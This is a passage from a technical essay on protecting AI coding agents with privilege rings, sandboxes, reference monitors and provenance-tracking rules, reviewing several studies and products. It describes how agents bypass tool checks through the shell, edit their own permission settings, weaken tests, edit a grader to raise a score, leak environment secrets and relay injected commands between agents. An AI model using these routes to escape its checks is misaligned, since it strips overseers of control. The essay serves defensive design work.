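Four programs use the coding agent's objects. Three start in ring 1: the harness because it writes the audit log, the build server because it holds the deployment credential, and the training job because it writes the checkpoint. The coding agent starts in ring 2, along with the source file. Ring 0 contains only the operating system and the central policy.

| Object | Starting ring | What executes, loads or trusts it | Ring from the algorithm | Ring after cutting edges |
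|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 3 | Coding agent | 2 | 3 |
| Source file | 2 | Coding agent, build server | 1 | 2 |
| Test file | 3 | Coding agent, build server | 1 | 2 |
| Notes file | 3 | Coding agent | 2 | 2 |
| Permission settings | 3 | Harness | 1 | 1 |
| Deployment credential | 1 | Build server | 1 | 1 |
| Audit log | 1 | People who investigate incidents | 1 | 1 |
| Grader | 3 | Training job | 1 | 1 |
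| Training data | 3 | Training job | 1 | 1 |
| Model checkpoint | 1 | Whatever system runs the model next | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm puts eight of the ten objects in ring 1. The source file is among them because the tests call its code, so the build server, which holds the credential, runs whatever the agent writes there. The agent, in ring 2, can now write to its notes but cannot fix the date bug. Moving the agent to ring 1 would let it edit the source file, but also the grader and its own permission settings.

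The algorithm gives the web page ring 2, but the developer's team cannot enforce that ring because the site's owner can change the page at any time. When the team cannot enforce the ring an object needs, it has to cut the edge instead, in this case by putting a checker between the page and the agent.

### Cutting an edge

To isolate the build, the team replaces the build server with two programs. The test runner executes the agent's code and never has the credential. The release program has the credential and handles only approved code. A change then goes through five steps:

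1. The harness copies the source and test files into a fresh container or virtual machine that has no credentials and no network connection.
2. The test runner compiles the code and runs the tests there.
3. The test results leave the environment, and the harness deletes everything else in it.
4. A reviewer approves the change, and an approved copy of the source goes into ring 1.
5. The release program builds and deploys the ring 1 copy.

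The edges from the working files to the build server are gone. New edges lead to the test runner, which can be in ring 2 because it has no more authority than the agent. The source file gets min(2, 2) = 2, so the agent can edit it again. The test file gets min(3, 2) = 2 rather than returning to ring 3, because the agent reads the test results and acts on them, and a ring 3 sub-agent that could edit the test might steer the main agent.

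The test runner must have no access to the credential. Li and colleagues describe an agent system in which every tool subprocess and sub-agent inherits the available credentials. If the harness started a test runner that way, the runner would still hold the credential, even in its own container. Sharing a cache of compiled files between the test runner and the release program would also reconnect them, since the agent's code could leave a file there for the release program to ship.

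Build recipes, the files that tell a build system which commands to run, are easy to overlook when assigning rings. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes an attempt to let a compiler open certain files while hiding their text from a coding agent. The paper notes that an agent that can edit a build recipe, or pass options to it, can make the build print a protected file. The recipe therefore needs at least as much protection as the files the build can open.

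Isolation also doesn't remove the edge created by trust in the test results. If the release program deployed any code that passed, the agent could still get faulty code into production by weakening the test. Step 4 is meant to prevent this. The team could also keep a second set of tests in ring 1 to run before each release.

Review and filtering can cut edges where isolation is impractical. *FreeBSD Mandatory Access Control Usage for Implementing Enterprise Security Policies* (2007) gives an example in which Jane may work at any integrity grade from 2 to 10, with higher grades more trusted. She drops to grade 2 to read Mary's report, decides that it is reliable, and passes a copy to John at grade 10. The policy now depends on her judgement. In *Toward Automated Information Flow Integrity Verification for Security Critical Applications*, Shankar proposes CW-Lite, a weaker form of Clark and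 Wilson's model that keeps the guarantees about flows between processes but requires less filtering and no formal proof of each program.

The number of checks can be manageable. Muthukumaran, Rueda and colleagues treated the placement of checks as a graph-cut problem, finding a small set of points that together block every unwanted path. For a web application running across several virtual machines, 27 additional checks at program entry points were enough to deal with remote attackers. An agent system would need its own count, and a check on free text is much harder to write than a check on a web form.

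### Microsoft's rings for actions

Two recent designs for agents also use four rings but assign them without an influence graph. The first is Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, which is for controlling agents as they run. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* cites operating-system kernels and privilege rings as models for the toolkit.

Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification dated May 2026, gives each action a ring according to three properties: whether it is administrative, whether anyone can undo it, and whether it only reads. The first line that applies decides:

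1. Administrative: ring 0.
2. Not reversible and not read-only: ring 1.
3. Read-only: ring 3.
4. Anything else: ring 2.

The agent has a ring of its own, which depends on a trust score. The system refuses all ring 0 actions through the normal interface, and a human engineer must authorise them separately. It allows any other action if the agent's ring number is no higher than the action's. Each ring also has default limits on resources:

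| Ring | Network | Files | Can start processes | Tools at once | Requests per second (burst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, root | Yes | All | Yes | 32 | 100 (200) |
| 1, privileged | Yes | All | Yes | 16 | 50 (100) |
| 2, standard | Listed destinations | Own directories and granted paths | Yes | 8 | 20 (40) |
| 3, sandbox | No | None | No | 2 | 5 (10) |

The defaults are not fully consistent. Reading a file is a ring 3 action, but an agent in ring 3 has no access to files. The specification limits ring 3 to 5 requests per second, or 300 a minute, while Microsoft's *Tutorial 06 — Execution Sandboxing* gives a limit of 10 calls a minute.

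An edit to the permission settings is a harder test of the classification. Suppose the coding agent is in ring 2 and adds a setting that lets it run any shell command. It uses the ordinary file-writing tool, which is not flagged as administrative. The edit is reversible, because the team can restore the old version, and it is not read-only. The first three lines of the classification therefore do not apply, so the edit is assigned to ring 2 and the ring check allows it. The path limit blocks the edit only if the settings file is outside the directories the agent may use, and some coding agents keep project settings inside the repository, where the limit may not block it.

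Reversibility is misleading here because restoring the file does not undo the commands the agent ran in the meantime. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a configuration change affects everything the agent does later. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that malicious software packages used in real attacks in May 2026 changed coding agents' settings so that the attacker's code ran at the start of each session.

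The rule cannot separate the settings from the source file because it classifies the kind of action, whatever the target. The tutorial shows how to override an action's ring by name, but moving the file-writing action to ring 1 would also stop the agent from fixing the date bug. For writes, a designer could combine the toolkit's rule with the influence graph:

required ring = min(ring of the action, ring of the target)

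The edit to the settings then needs ring 1, because min(2, 1) = 1, and the edit to the source file still needs only ring 2. Under the toolkit's rule, reading the deployment credential is a ring 3 action because it changes nothing, so reads need separate secrecy rules.

Microsoft's *ADR 0002* (2026), a record of the design decision, explains that four rings avoid the need for many agent-specific roles, but that detailed authorisation has to come from policies layered on top. A team could write such a policy to forbid changes to the settings file. Without that policy, the toolkit separately allows the edit and the later use of the new permission. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges that the toolkit does not detect when individually allowed actions form a harmful sequence.

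### The Trust and Authority Rings

Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, assign rings by role. They call the levels Trust and Authority Rings:

- Ring 0 is a fixed security kernel. It checks every tool call before and after the call runs, and no agent can rewrite it.
- Ring 1 is the human operator's layer. It decodes disguised commands and explains them before the operator approves anything.
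- Ring 2 contains agents that coordinate work, independent reviewers, and agents with short-lived permission for a particular job, such as security testing within one range of network addresses.
- Ring 3 contains the workers. They run in a sandbox, offline by default, with a restricted set of tools and paths.

The coding agent would be a ring 3 worker in this scheme. If the permission settings are part of the ring 0 policy, the agent's edit to them fails, whether or not anyone could undo it. Hegelich and colleagues list an agent rewriting its own policy files among the attacks the kernel must stop. They also distinguish a test run without network access from an arbitrary shell command, so a worker can have permission to run tests without getting a general-purpose shell.

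Fixing the contents of ring 0 in advance protects the files the designers knew about, but not others, such as a company's own startup script that selects the policy file. The team still has to use the graph to trace what influences ring 0.

The researchers tested the ring 0 checks on 132 attacks and 120 ordinary tool calls. The checks blocked 124 attacks at first, and all 132 after the researchers added five rules to catch the other eight. They blocked no ordinary calls in either round. The initial result is a better guide to new attacks, because the researchers wrote the five rules for attacks they had already seen. Both results come from prepared tool calls in the researchers' own benchmark, with no live agent searching for gaps.

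In a separate test, Hegelich and colleagues built an idealised policy that set the limits for each task without error but judged each action alone. It missed 4 of 12 multi-step attacks. In one, an agent wrote an encoded secret to a notes file, and a second agent sent the file's contents to a permitted website. Correct labels therefore don't make it safe to judge each action separately.

### Wrong labels and missing edges

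The algorithm assigns the right rings only if people give it an accurate list and accurate edges. A missing edge is harder to notice than an unnecessary one, because it leaves an object too exposed without causing any visible problem. An unnecessary edge makes a ring too strict, which stops work, so someone usually complains. When a team is unsure whether a program uses a file, it should therefore draw the edge and remove it later if the program doesn't use the file.

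Missing edges are common in ordinary software. *Integrity Walls* (Vijayakumar, Schiffman and Jaeger, 2012) reports that developers often miss some of the points where attackers can reach a program, and so leave them undefended. Chen's *Analysis of access control policies in operating systems* attributes frequent misconfigurations to the complexity of the controls and the size of the policies. Even the default policies that experts ship contain errors. Shankar found and fixed several in SELinux's policies for OpenSSH, a remote-login program, and vsftpd, a file-transfer server.

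SpecterOps reports that in about 95% of the organisations where it has installed its product, the group containing all ordinary users has some path to control of the whole directory. The company sells a tool for finding such paths, and its customers may not be typical. It also describes organisations where small permission changes had eroded tiers that took over a year to set up. The same can happen to rings, so the team should rerun the algorithm whenever it adds a tool, a credential or a build step. Recording which files each program opens during a normal run can reveal missing edges, but only for the code that runs.

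Adding more rings does not solve this. The algorithm works with twenty rings as easily as with four, but every boundary that useful information has to cross inward needs a checker or a reviewer, and every extra label is another chance for error. *Analyzing Integrity Protection in the SELinux Example Policy* (Jaeger, 2003) tested that policy against Biba's strict rules, then looked for ways to resolve the conflicts using Clark and Wilson's rules. The proposed minimum set of fully trusted components still included 30 types of subject, and protecting them needed further work. A new ring is worth adding only when some subject should be able to change one group of objects but not another, and a rule for those particular objects would not be enough.

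A language model could draft the list by reading build recipes and startup scripts, saving much tedious work. But it could omit an edge by mistake, or because a comment in the repository wrongly marks a script as unused. If the drafting model is also the agent that the rings will restrict, it may benefit from the omission. Hegelich and colleagues allow a model to propose the limits for a task but never to define its own authority.

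The algorithm makes part of this division easy to enforce. If the rings of agents and running programs stay fixed, adding an edge from a file or lowering a file's starting ring never lets more subjects change a file. A team could therefore automatically accept those two kinds of proposal from a model, since a false one can at most block legitimate work. A person should approve any proposal that removes an edge, raises a ring number or changes the ring of an agent or program. For example, lowering an agent's ring number would let it write to more objects. Omissions remain the weak point because the approval rule doesn't help with an edge that nobody proposed.

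## Placing the check where the agent cannot avoid or alter it

Putting the permission settings in ring 1 protects them only if some mechanism compares the agent's ring with the file's ring on every write. A designer could put this check in the prompt, the model's training, the file-writing tool, the harness, the operating system or a virtual machine around the whole agent. Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor rule out some of these places and show where the others are weak.

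| Where the rule is | Does the check always run? | Can the agent alter it? | Can people verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | No separate check exists | Later text in the context can override the rule | No |
| Model's training | It influences every output but guarantees none | Text in the context can change how the model responds | No |
| One tool | Only when the agent uses that tool | Yes, if it can edit the tool's files | Usually, because the code is short |
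| Harness | On every tool call, but not on what a program does after it starts | Yes, if a tool can write to the harness's files or memory | The rules, yes; the whole harness, rarely |
| Operating system | On every file or network request the policy covers | Only with administrator rights or through a flaw in the kernel, the system's privileged core | The policy, yes; a general-purpose kernel, no |
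| Virtual machine | On everything that crosses its boundary, but nothing inside | Only through a flaw in the software that runs it | The policy, yes; that software, only in part |

No place in the table fully meets the last requirement, which for Anderson meant that the mechanism must be small enough to analyse. Li and colleagues rate sandboxes as fully meeting all three requirements, but for the last one they ask only whether people can check the policy in advance. They cite seL4, a small kernel that researchers have proved correct, as evidence that Anderson's standard is achievable, but coding agents mostly run on far larger kernels.

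### Rules that the model applies to itself

Prompt rules meet none of the requirements. In an internal test, Microsoft gave an agent only written safety instructions and ran it on 60 prompts that Microsoft had written, 45 of them adversarial. It reports a policy violation rate of 26.67%. Microsoft published the test to introduce its own toolkit, so the exact rate matters less than the fact that violations were common.

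Training can make a model more likely to follow the right instructions. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to build privilege levels into the model this way. They ranked the developer's system message above the user's messages, and both above tool output. They then generated training examples that taught the model to follow lower-ranked text when it agreed with higher-ranked text, and otherwise to refuse it or answer as if it were not there. In the running example, if a web page contained a sentence telling the agent to edit its permission settings, a model trained this way should ignore it and keep working on the date bug.

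The method made GPT-3.5 much more robust, even against kinds of attack it had not seen in training, and only slightly reduced its ordinary abilities. OpenAI later expanded the ranking in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The late-2025 version has five levels of authority (root, system, developer, user and guideline), and text from tools has no authority by default.

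Nothing outside the model enforces these levels, although they resemble rings. In Multics, the processor compared ring numbers that an outer-ring program could not change. In a language model, the labels and the untrusted text enter the same network, which also determines how much weight the labels get. Li and colleagues therefore judge the hierarchy neither tamper-proof nor verifiable. They give it partial credit in their table for being hard to bypass, but write in the text that all defences of this kind fail all three requirements. Partial credit seems fairer, since the training affects every response, even though it does not fully determine any of them.

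The instruction hierarchy is still worth having because it reduces the number of bad tool calls that other checks have to catch, and it can help when those checks would allow a bad action. For example, the agent has permission to edit the source file, so only the model's own judgement can stop it from following a page's bad suggestion to change the code. But the hierarchy resolves conflicts between instructions, so it helps less when an agent edits the test file because that is the easiest way to do what the developer asked.

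### Checks in a tool or in the harness

A check written in ordinary code can refuse a tool call whatever the model outputs. The simplest version is built into one tool, such as a file-writing tool that rejects any path outside the repository. But that check covers only that tool, so an agent that also has a shell can still write to those paths with a command.

A check in the harness covers more because it intercepts every tool call. It also adds little delay. Microsoft (2026) says its Agent Governance Toolkit evaluates 99% of actions in less than 0.1 milliseconds each, far less than the time a model takes to respond.

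However, the harness can't check everything that follows from a request. It can inspect a command that runs the test suite, but the tests may then open any file the process can reach. Rules that forbid particular commands are also weak, because another command can often do the same thing. Li and colleagues add that the file a path refers to can change between the check and the write, a flaw that defeated earlier security tools that intercepted requests to the operating system. They still grade harness checks as impossible to bypass, which is true only of the tool call itself.

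The harness also has to run where the agent cannot alter it. According to *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party summary, Microsoft's toolkit enforces its rules in Python code rather than in the kernel, and its documentation recommends running agents in separate containers. Runtime Guard, which sells agent-security software, quotes the documentation's statement that "the policy engine and agents run in the same process". If a tool runs arbitrary Python code in that process, the code could change the policy engine in memory.

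Pirch and colleagues found the same arrangement in many of the personal-assistant agents they surveyed, with tools, memory and file access all running in one trust domain. They also describe a less obvious way to defeat a correct check. If an added program can replace a helper script or change where the system looks for commands, the harness approves a call to a trusted tool but a different program runs. The tool list and the files each tool depends on therefore need at least as much protection as the objects they guard.

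### Comparing agents with operating systems

*Ring-0 by Default*, published in autumn 2026, is the most detailed study here of where coding agents place their checks. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, sorted them into 19 subsystems and looked for an agent's version of each. They searched product documentation, source code and research papers. Starting from textbooks let them notice protections that agents lack entirely, which a list of known attacks on agents might have missed. The result was:

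- 11 mechanisms carried over with essentially the same behaviour.
- 26 exist, but their protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that another route avoids.
- 65 are missing.
- 14 exist in a changed form. For example, resuming a session restores its text but not the running programs.

Nine of the 116 also pose a problem that operating systems don't have. For example, the tokens a model processes are both a resource and money. Of the 11 that carried over, only four are protections, and all four act at the boundary between the agent and the computer it runs on. The missing protections include privilege rings, resource limits and a log the agent cannot rewrite.

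The totals are a rough guide because a missing debugger counts as much as a missing privilege ring, and "missing" means that the researchers found no counterpart. They based 84 of the verdicts on their own analysis and tested 25 mechanisms in thirteen experiments. Of those 25 mechanisms, 16 matched the analysis, seven needed a more precise description, and two moved from missing to partly present.

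The experiments used Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, all running the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol. In scripted runs, a program issued the tool calls instead of the model, which showed whether the software would block an action once it was attempted. In real-model runs, the model chose its own actions, which showed whether the action happened in practice.

The researchers also varied the permission mode, which determines how much an agent may do without approval. They tested the default mode, a file-editing mode with fewer interruptions, and a bypass mode that skips approvals. Four of the experiments are directly relevant to where to place a check.

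In this test, the agent had to write a harmless file outside its workspace. In bypass mode, Gemini CLI's file tool refused, but those of Codex CLI and Claude Code did not. A shell command succeeded in all three products. With the real model, Gemini CLI's agent wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after its file tool had refused. In the default and editing modes, Codex CLI's kernel sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt both stopped the write. The bypass-mode result is partly what a user should expect when approvals are skipped, but it shows that a rule in one tool does not stop the agent from doing the same thing with another.

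In the network access test, the agent had to fetch a page from an internal host, such as a server on a company's private network. The built-in fetch tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address, but a shell command reached the host in all three products. The real model reached the host in all five runs with Codex CLI, which has no built-in fetch tool, and in one of five with Gemini CLI. It never tried with Claude Code, but no check in the software would have stopped a shell request. The model was the same in all three products, so the difference probably comes from the instructions and tools each product gives it.

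All three agents could edit their own settings files in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI could also do so in the editing mode. Each result occurred in all five runs. The researchers did not test whether the products then applied the new settings. Still, a policy should block the agent's access to these files first, and approval modes alone did not always block it.

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex CLI's reviewer both use a model to decide whether to approve an action. According to Runtime Guard, auto mode was introduced because users tired of constant approval prompts and switched them off. Li and colleagues tested each monitor with five kinds of failure, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection, and every one led to a block after one to three minutes of retries. Codex CLI's reviewer approved all 30 harmless actions, and Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it.

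These are good results for reliability, but they don't show whether an agent could persuade a monitor to approve something harmful, because the researchers did not test this. The agent has some means of persuasion, since both monitors read the text of the proposed action, and Codex CLI's reviewer also reads tool output and the agent's justification. The agent can write to the file that stores the reviewer's verdict. Monitoring also uses many input tokens, about 6,000 per action for Codex CLI and 30,000 to 180,000 for Claude Code.

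The other experiments include tests of the agent's notes, session records and sub-agents. The sub-agents could write outside the workspace exactly when their parent agents could.

These findings apply to particular versions of three products, run without their interactive interfaces. Five successes in five runs is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. The researchers report no attack success rates because they tested whether boundaries hold, not how often an attacker gets through. The scripted results matter more to a designer because they do not depend on the model. The real-model results all come from one OpenAI model, and other companies make two of the three products it ran in.

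### Putting the rule on the whole process

The file tool, a shell command and a test script all have to ask the kernel to open a file. A rule at that point therefore covers all of them. To protect the permission settings while the agent fixes the date bug:

1. A launcher that the agent cannot edit starts the agent's tool process and limits its writes to the source folder and a temporary folder.
2. The model asks for a shell command that runs the tests. The shell and the test program inherit the limits.
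3. A line in the tests tries to open the permission settings for writing.
4. The kernel compares the request with the limits and refuses it, although neither the harness nor any tool saw the attempt coming.

On Linux, a process can set such limits with Landlock, a kernel feature that lets it permanently give up rights for itself and any programs it later starts. TapPass' *Sandboxing AI agents* describes such kernel sandboxes as finer-grained than containers and virtual machines, because they can restrict a single process without a separate environment.

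Landlock has no effect if the launcher doesn't apply it. Mandatory policy modules such as SELinux and AppArmor avoid this problem because an administrator loads the policy in advance, and the kernel applies it whenever a matching program runs.

A separate user account is often the simplest measure. If the agent runs under its own account and an administrator owns the settings file and its folder, ordinary discretionary permissions prevent the agent from writing to the file, and the agent cannot loosen them because it does not own the file. The developer keeps using her own account for everything else.

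Separate accounts also help protect credentials. In another experiment, Li and colleagues found that in all three products, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, including secrets such as access keys. When they asked the real model to read such a secret, it revealed the value in 9 of 15 runs. With Gemini CLI, it masked the secret every time.

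A safer design keeps the deployment credential in a separate process, a small program called a broker that runs under another account. The agent asks the broker to deploy an approved version, and the broker checks the request and forwards it with the credential. The agent never sees the credential, so injected text cannot make the agent reveal it. The agent can still misuse any request that the broker accepts, so the broker should offer a few narrow operations instead of forwarding whatever it receives.

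A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel. Even an agent that gains administrator rights inside the virtual machine cannot reach settings outside it, unless the agent also finds a flaw in the virtual machine software. But the virtual machine does not protect a settings file stored inside it.

| Mechanism | Main cost | What people must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel sandbox | Someone has to list every path and connection that builds and tests need | The kernel and the launcher |
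| Mandatory policy module | Writing and updating the policy takes specialist knowledge | The kernel, the policy and its administrator |
| Separate user account | The agent and the developer have to share some files across accounts | The kernel and any privileged program the agent can call |
| Credential broker | Each outside service needs its own set of permitted requests | The broker and the service it contacts |
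| Virtual machine | It uses more memory, starts more slowly and needs files copied in and out | The virtual machine software and any shared folders |

Rules on a process do not automatically apply to work that it hands to another program. Pirch and colleagues encountered this problem when they built a monitor to record what agents did. An agent could use Docker's background service to start a container, and the new processes belonged to the service, so the monitor missed them until the researchers added more filters. A sandboxed agent that can contact such a service may also be able to use it to write a file that the agent cannot write directly. The policy therefore has to cover connections to local services as well as files.

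A sandbox can be quick to set up. In *The Container Was Always There*, suthakamal reports installing NVIDIA's OpenShell, whose components run outside the agent's process, in three minutes and having a sandbox running within five. This is one user's experience, and the harder work of deciding what an agent needs comes afterwards. Compatibility problems can discourage use. Nanobot, one of the agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, can sandbox its tools only on Linux, so its developers leave the sandbox off by default.

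A kernel rule also cannot evaluate the content an agent writes or sends. It can allow or refuse a write to the source file, but it cannot distinguish a correct date function from a faulty one. It can restrict connections to a list of sites, but an agent might still send private data to one of them. Harness checks remain useful here because they can inspect a tool call's arguments. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* recommends planning for the model to be compromised, and combining process boundaries, separate credentials and network filtering with human approval and logs.

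### One privilege level inside the sandbox

Li and colleagues object that defences of this kind guard only the agent's boundary. Everything inside still shares one privilege level, so an attacker who injects a sentence can use any permission the task requires. In their assessment, sandboxing an agent supplies none of the missing internal protections.

Tests by Pirch and colleagues support this. They tried 16 attacks on each of four agents and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a container, with its configuration built into the container image and its credentials out of reach. The container protected much of what was outside the agent's working area, stopping attempts to overwrite the agent's core files, change its configuration, collect its credentials,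 read its environment variables and fetch arbitrary web pages. But it protected little inside that area, and the other 11 attacks succeeded, including tampering with the agent's memory, its logs and other users' data.

The strength of this objection depends on the object. The coding agent never needs to write to the grader or its permission settings, so a rule at the edge can refuse every such write. For these objects, the agent's single privilege level inside doesn't matter, because nothing inside has the right to change them. The objection is much stronger for the source file and the notes, because the agent must be able to write to both, so the edge has to let those writes through.

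A designer can create a second level by adding another boundary inside the first, as in the earlier split between a reader agent and an editor agent. If each runs under its own account, the kernel enforces their different permissions. Each also needs its own process and model context, since a shared context would expose the agent that can edit the code to the page's text. Pirch and colleagues propose something similar for individual tools, giving each call only the data it needs, but they found no deliberate isolation of this kind in any of the four agents.

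Splitting the agent requires extra model calls and leaves each part with less information. The editor also still needs output from the reader. If the editor acts on the reader's free-text summary, an instruction from the web page can reach the editor in a message that the kernel's rules allow.

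## Writing rules for tool calls that follow where data came from

Even when the coding agent is split into a reader and an editor, a sentence on a web page can still prompt the editor to write to the source file. The kernel can check that the editor is allowed to write to that file, but it has no record of what prompted the write. To enforce a rule that depends on what prompted a write, the system has to track where the data behind each tool call came from.

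### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system destroyed the company's billing records. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system gave it a licence to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence.

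The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and no way to specify which one it was using for a particular write. The system's engineers added a call that let a program choose between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of this problem, in which untrusted content exploits the user's authority. The web page in the running example has no right to change the agent's permission settings, but the agent runs with the developer's rights, and a sentence on the page may cause the model to use those rights to change the settings.

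Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies an object and authorises its use. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user without access to the billing file would have no such capability to pass. Similarly, a harness could give the agent a handle to the date module instead of a tool that accepts any path. The agent could not then use a path copied from a web page.

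This protects files the agent has no handle for, but it doesn't control what the agent writes to the date module. An agent with two handles can also be persuaded to use the wrong one. The code of Hardy's compiler fixed which capability it used for which purpose, whereas a language model chooses each time, after reading the page. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) formally defines freedom from such attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity, the kind of property that Biba's rules protect.

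A list of allowed tools has the same weakness. To fix the date bug, the agent needs to fetch pages, write files and run tests, and an injected instruction can do damage with those same three tools. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compares its system with a defence that asks a model which tools a task needs and removes the rest. That defence stopped fewer attacks, and the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks under it. It ignored the arguments of each call, so it could only block a tool altogether or allow every use of it.

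Separate tool lists for each agent don't solve the problem either. Ji and colleagues installed a search agent with hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked before every search. The agent had no tool for unlocking doors, but it broadcast the request to the other agents, and a smart-lock agent carried it out.

### How SEAgent matches paths

SEAgent, the mandatory access control system that Ji and colleagues built, bases its rules on the route information has taken. It needs labels on everything that takes part:

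- A tool's label describes what it acts on (local, external or physical), what it does (read, write or execute), and how sensitive the operation is (low, moderate or high). It also records whether the output is trusted or unfiltered, and whether it is general or personal.
- An agent is trusted or unfiltered.
- A database that agents search for background material has labels for trust and privacy.

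Suppose someone labels the coding agent's fetch tool as external, read, low and unfiltered, and its file-writing tool as local, write and moderate. The date bug then goes as follows:

1. The developer's request starts a graph with two nodes, the developer and the agent, and an arrow from one to the other.
2. The agent calls the fetch tool. SEAgent adds a node for the call, and when the page arrives, an arrow from that node back to the agent.
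3. The agent asks to write to the date module. SEAgent adds a node for this call and stores its arguments there.
4. Before the write runs, SEAgent compares the graph with its rules, starting with the most specific. The first rule that matches decides whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user.

The main rule against prompt injection is:

deny if the graph contains tool A → * → tool B, where A is external and unfiltered, and B writes or executes with moderate or high sensitivity

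The star matches any node. Here the path is fetch → agent → write, every condition holds, and SEAgent blocks the write. It would block the write even if the page were harmless. A write before the fetch would succeed, as it would under Biba's low-water mark.

Labels are attached to tools, not to the files those tools change, so a rule that uses only labels treats a write to the date module the same as a write to the permission settings. A team can add a stricter rule for the settings file by testing a call's arguments against a text pattern that matches the file's path.

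The published matching algorithm compares a pattern only with paths of the same length, so the wildcard (*) stands for exactly one node. Under that algorithm, the rule would miss fetch → reader → editor → write, the path data takes in a system that splits reading from editing. Ji and colleagues describe the wildcard as covering indirect routes, so their software may match more paths than the published algorithm does. A team that adopts the rule should test it on a longer path.

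### What the SEAgent tests measured

AgentDojo, one of the two collections on which SEAgent stopped every attack, is a benchmark that hides instructions in the data that tools return. Its tasks involve banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. Overall, 39.1% of attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded, with rates ranging from 10.4% in travel tasks to 84.1% in Slack tasks.

The other collection, InjecAgent, has 80 tools. Ji and colleagues extended it with attacks that plant instructions in a searchable database. These attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent in 50% to 80% of cases, depending on the kind of harm. SEAgent's rules took effect about as often as attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, which suggests that the model itself did not follow the planted instructions in most of the other cases.

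The rule blocks every sensitive action that follows an unfiltered external read, which makes an attack success rate of zero less surprising. It is harder to tell how much ordinary work the rule blocks, because Ji and colleagues report only attack success for AgentDojo. They measured usefulness on API-Bank, a separate set of 214 tasks.

| Tools in the task | Correct calls, unprotected | Correct calls, SEAgent | Harmless tasks blocked |
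|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 0% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 5.1% |

These results come from a version in which a model condensed each conversation into one request. In the original multi-turn format, with SEAgent's memory component switched on, average correctness was 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues call the difference modest, but on two-tool tasks correctness fell from 74.4% to 50.0%. On a multi-agent benchmark, SEAgent matched or beat the baseline, but that run had no labels and enforced no rules, so it doesn't show how the rules affect performance.

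Only two harmless tasks triggered a block. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered", and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. This conflicts with their own criteria, because the public can edit Wikipedia and the criteria class anything published directly from public channels as unfiltered.

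The zeros also depend on correct labels. Ji and colleagues had a model propose labels, which people then checked. On the InjecAgent tools, the model's labels agreed closely with the labels people assigned independently (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.95 overall), but agreement on sensitivity was lower (0.77). The model rated a tool that opens web addresses as low sensitivity, but people rated it moderate. The main rule never applies to low-sensitivity tools, so that mistake alone would exempt the tool.

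### Unmatched calls, permanent exceptions and agents without attackers

SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches. Suppose the coding agent has read nothing from outside and edits the grader to raise the successor model's score. The path is developer → agent → write, which none of the published rules matches, so SEAgent allows the edit. Ji and colleagues' assumption about hostile input excludes this case.

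SEAgent's rule language can express the missing prohibition as a rule that denies any path from an agent to a writing tool whose argument matches the grader's location. But when the default is "allow", someone has to think in advance of every object that needs such a rule. A forgotten object goes unnoticed, like a missing edge in the influence graph. If the default were to block, the same oversight would show up as a failed task.

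When a rule's outcome is "ask", the user can choose to always allow the pattern. SEAgent then adds a rule that permits that exact path and ranks it above the general one. The published rules all deny, so the attack tests provide no evidence about how people would use this option. The option makes the control partly discretionary, since a developer in a hurry can permanently remove a restriction on her agent. If the stored path includes the tools but not their arguments, always allowing an edit that follows a page read also allows any later edit that follows any page read. A team could limit exceptions to a single task and prohibit them for ring 1 objects.

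### Progent: rules on tools and arguments

Progent, Shi and colleagues' system, blocks tool calls by default. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, and rules that forbid override rules that allow. For the date bug, the policy might let the agent fetch pages from one documentation site, write to the date module and run the test suite. A write to the permission settings matches no rule, so Progent blocks it regardless of what the web page contains.

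Writing such a policy for every task by hand would be impractical, so a language model drafts it from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. The revising model reads tool output and is therefore open to injection itself. Progent deals with this by comparing each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

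A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all hold at once, searches for a tool call that P′ allows and P does not. If it finds none, the change only narrows the agent's permissions. If the web page persuades the model to add the settings file, the solver finds the new write, and Progent requires approval. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals.

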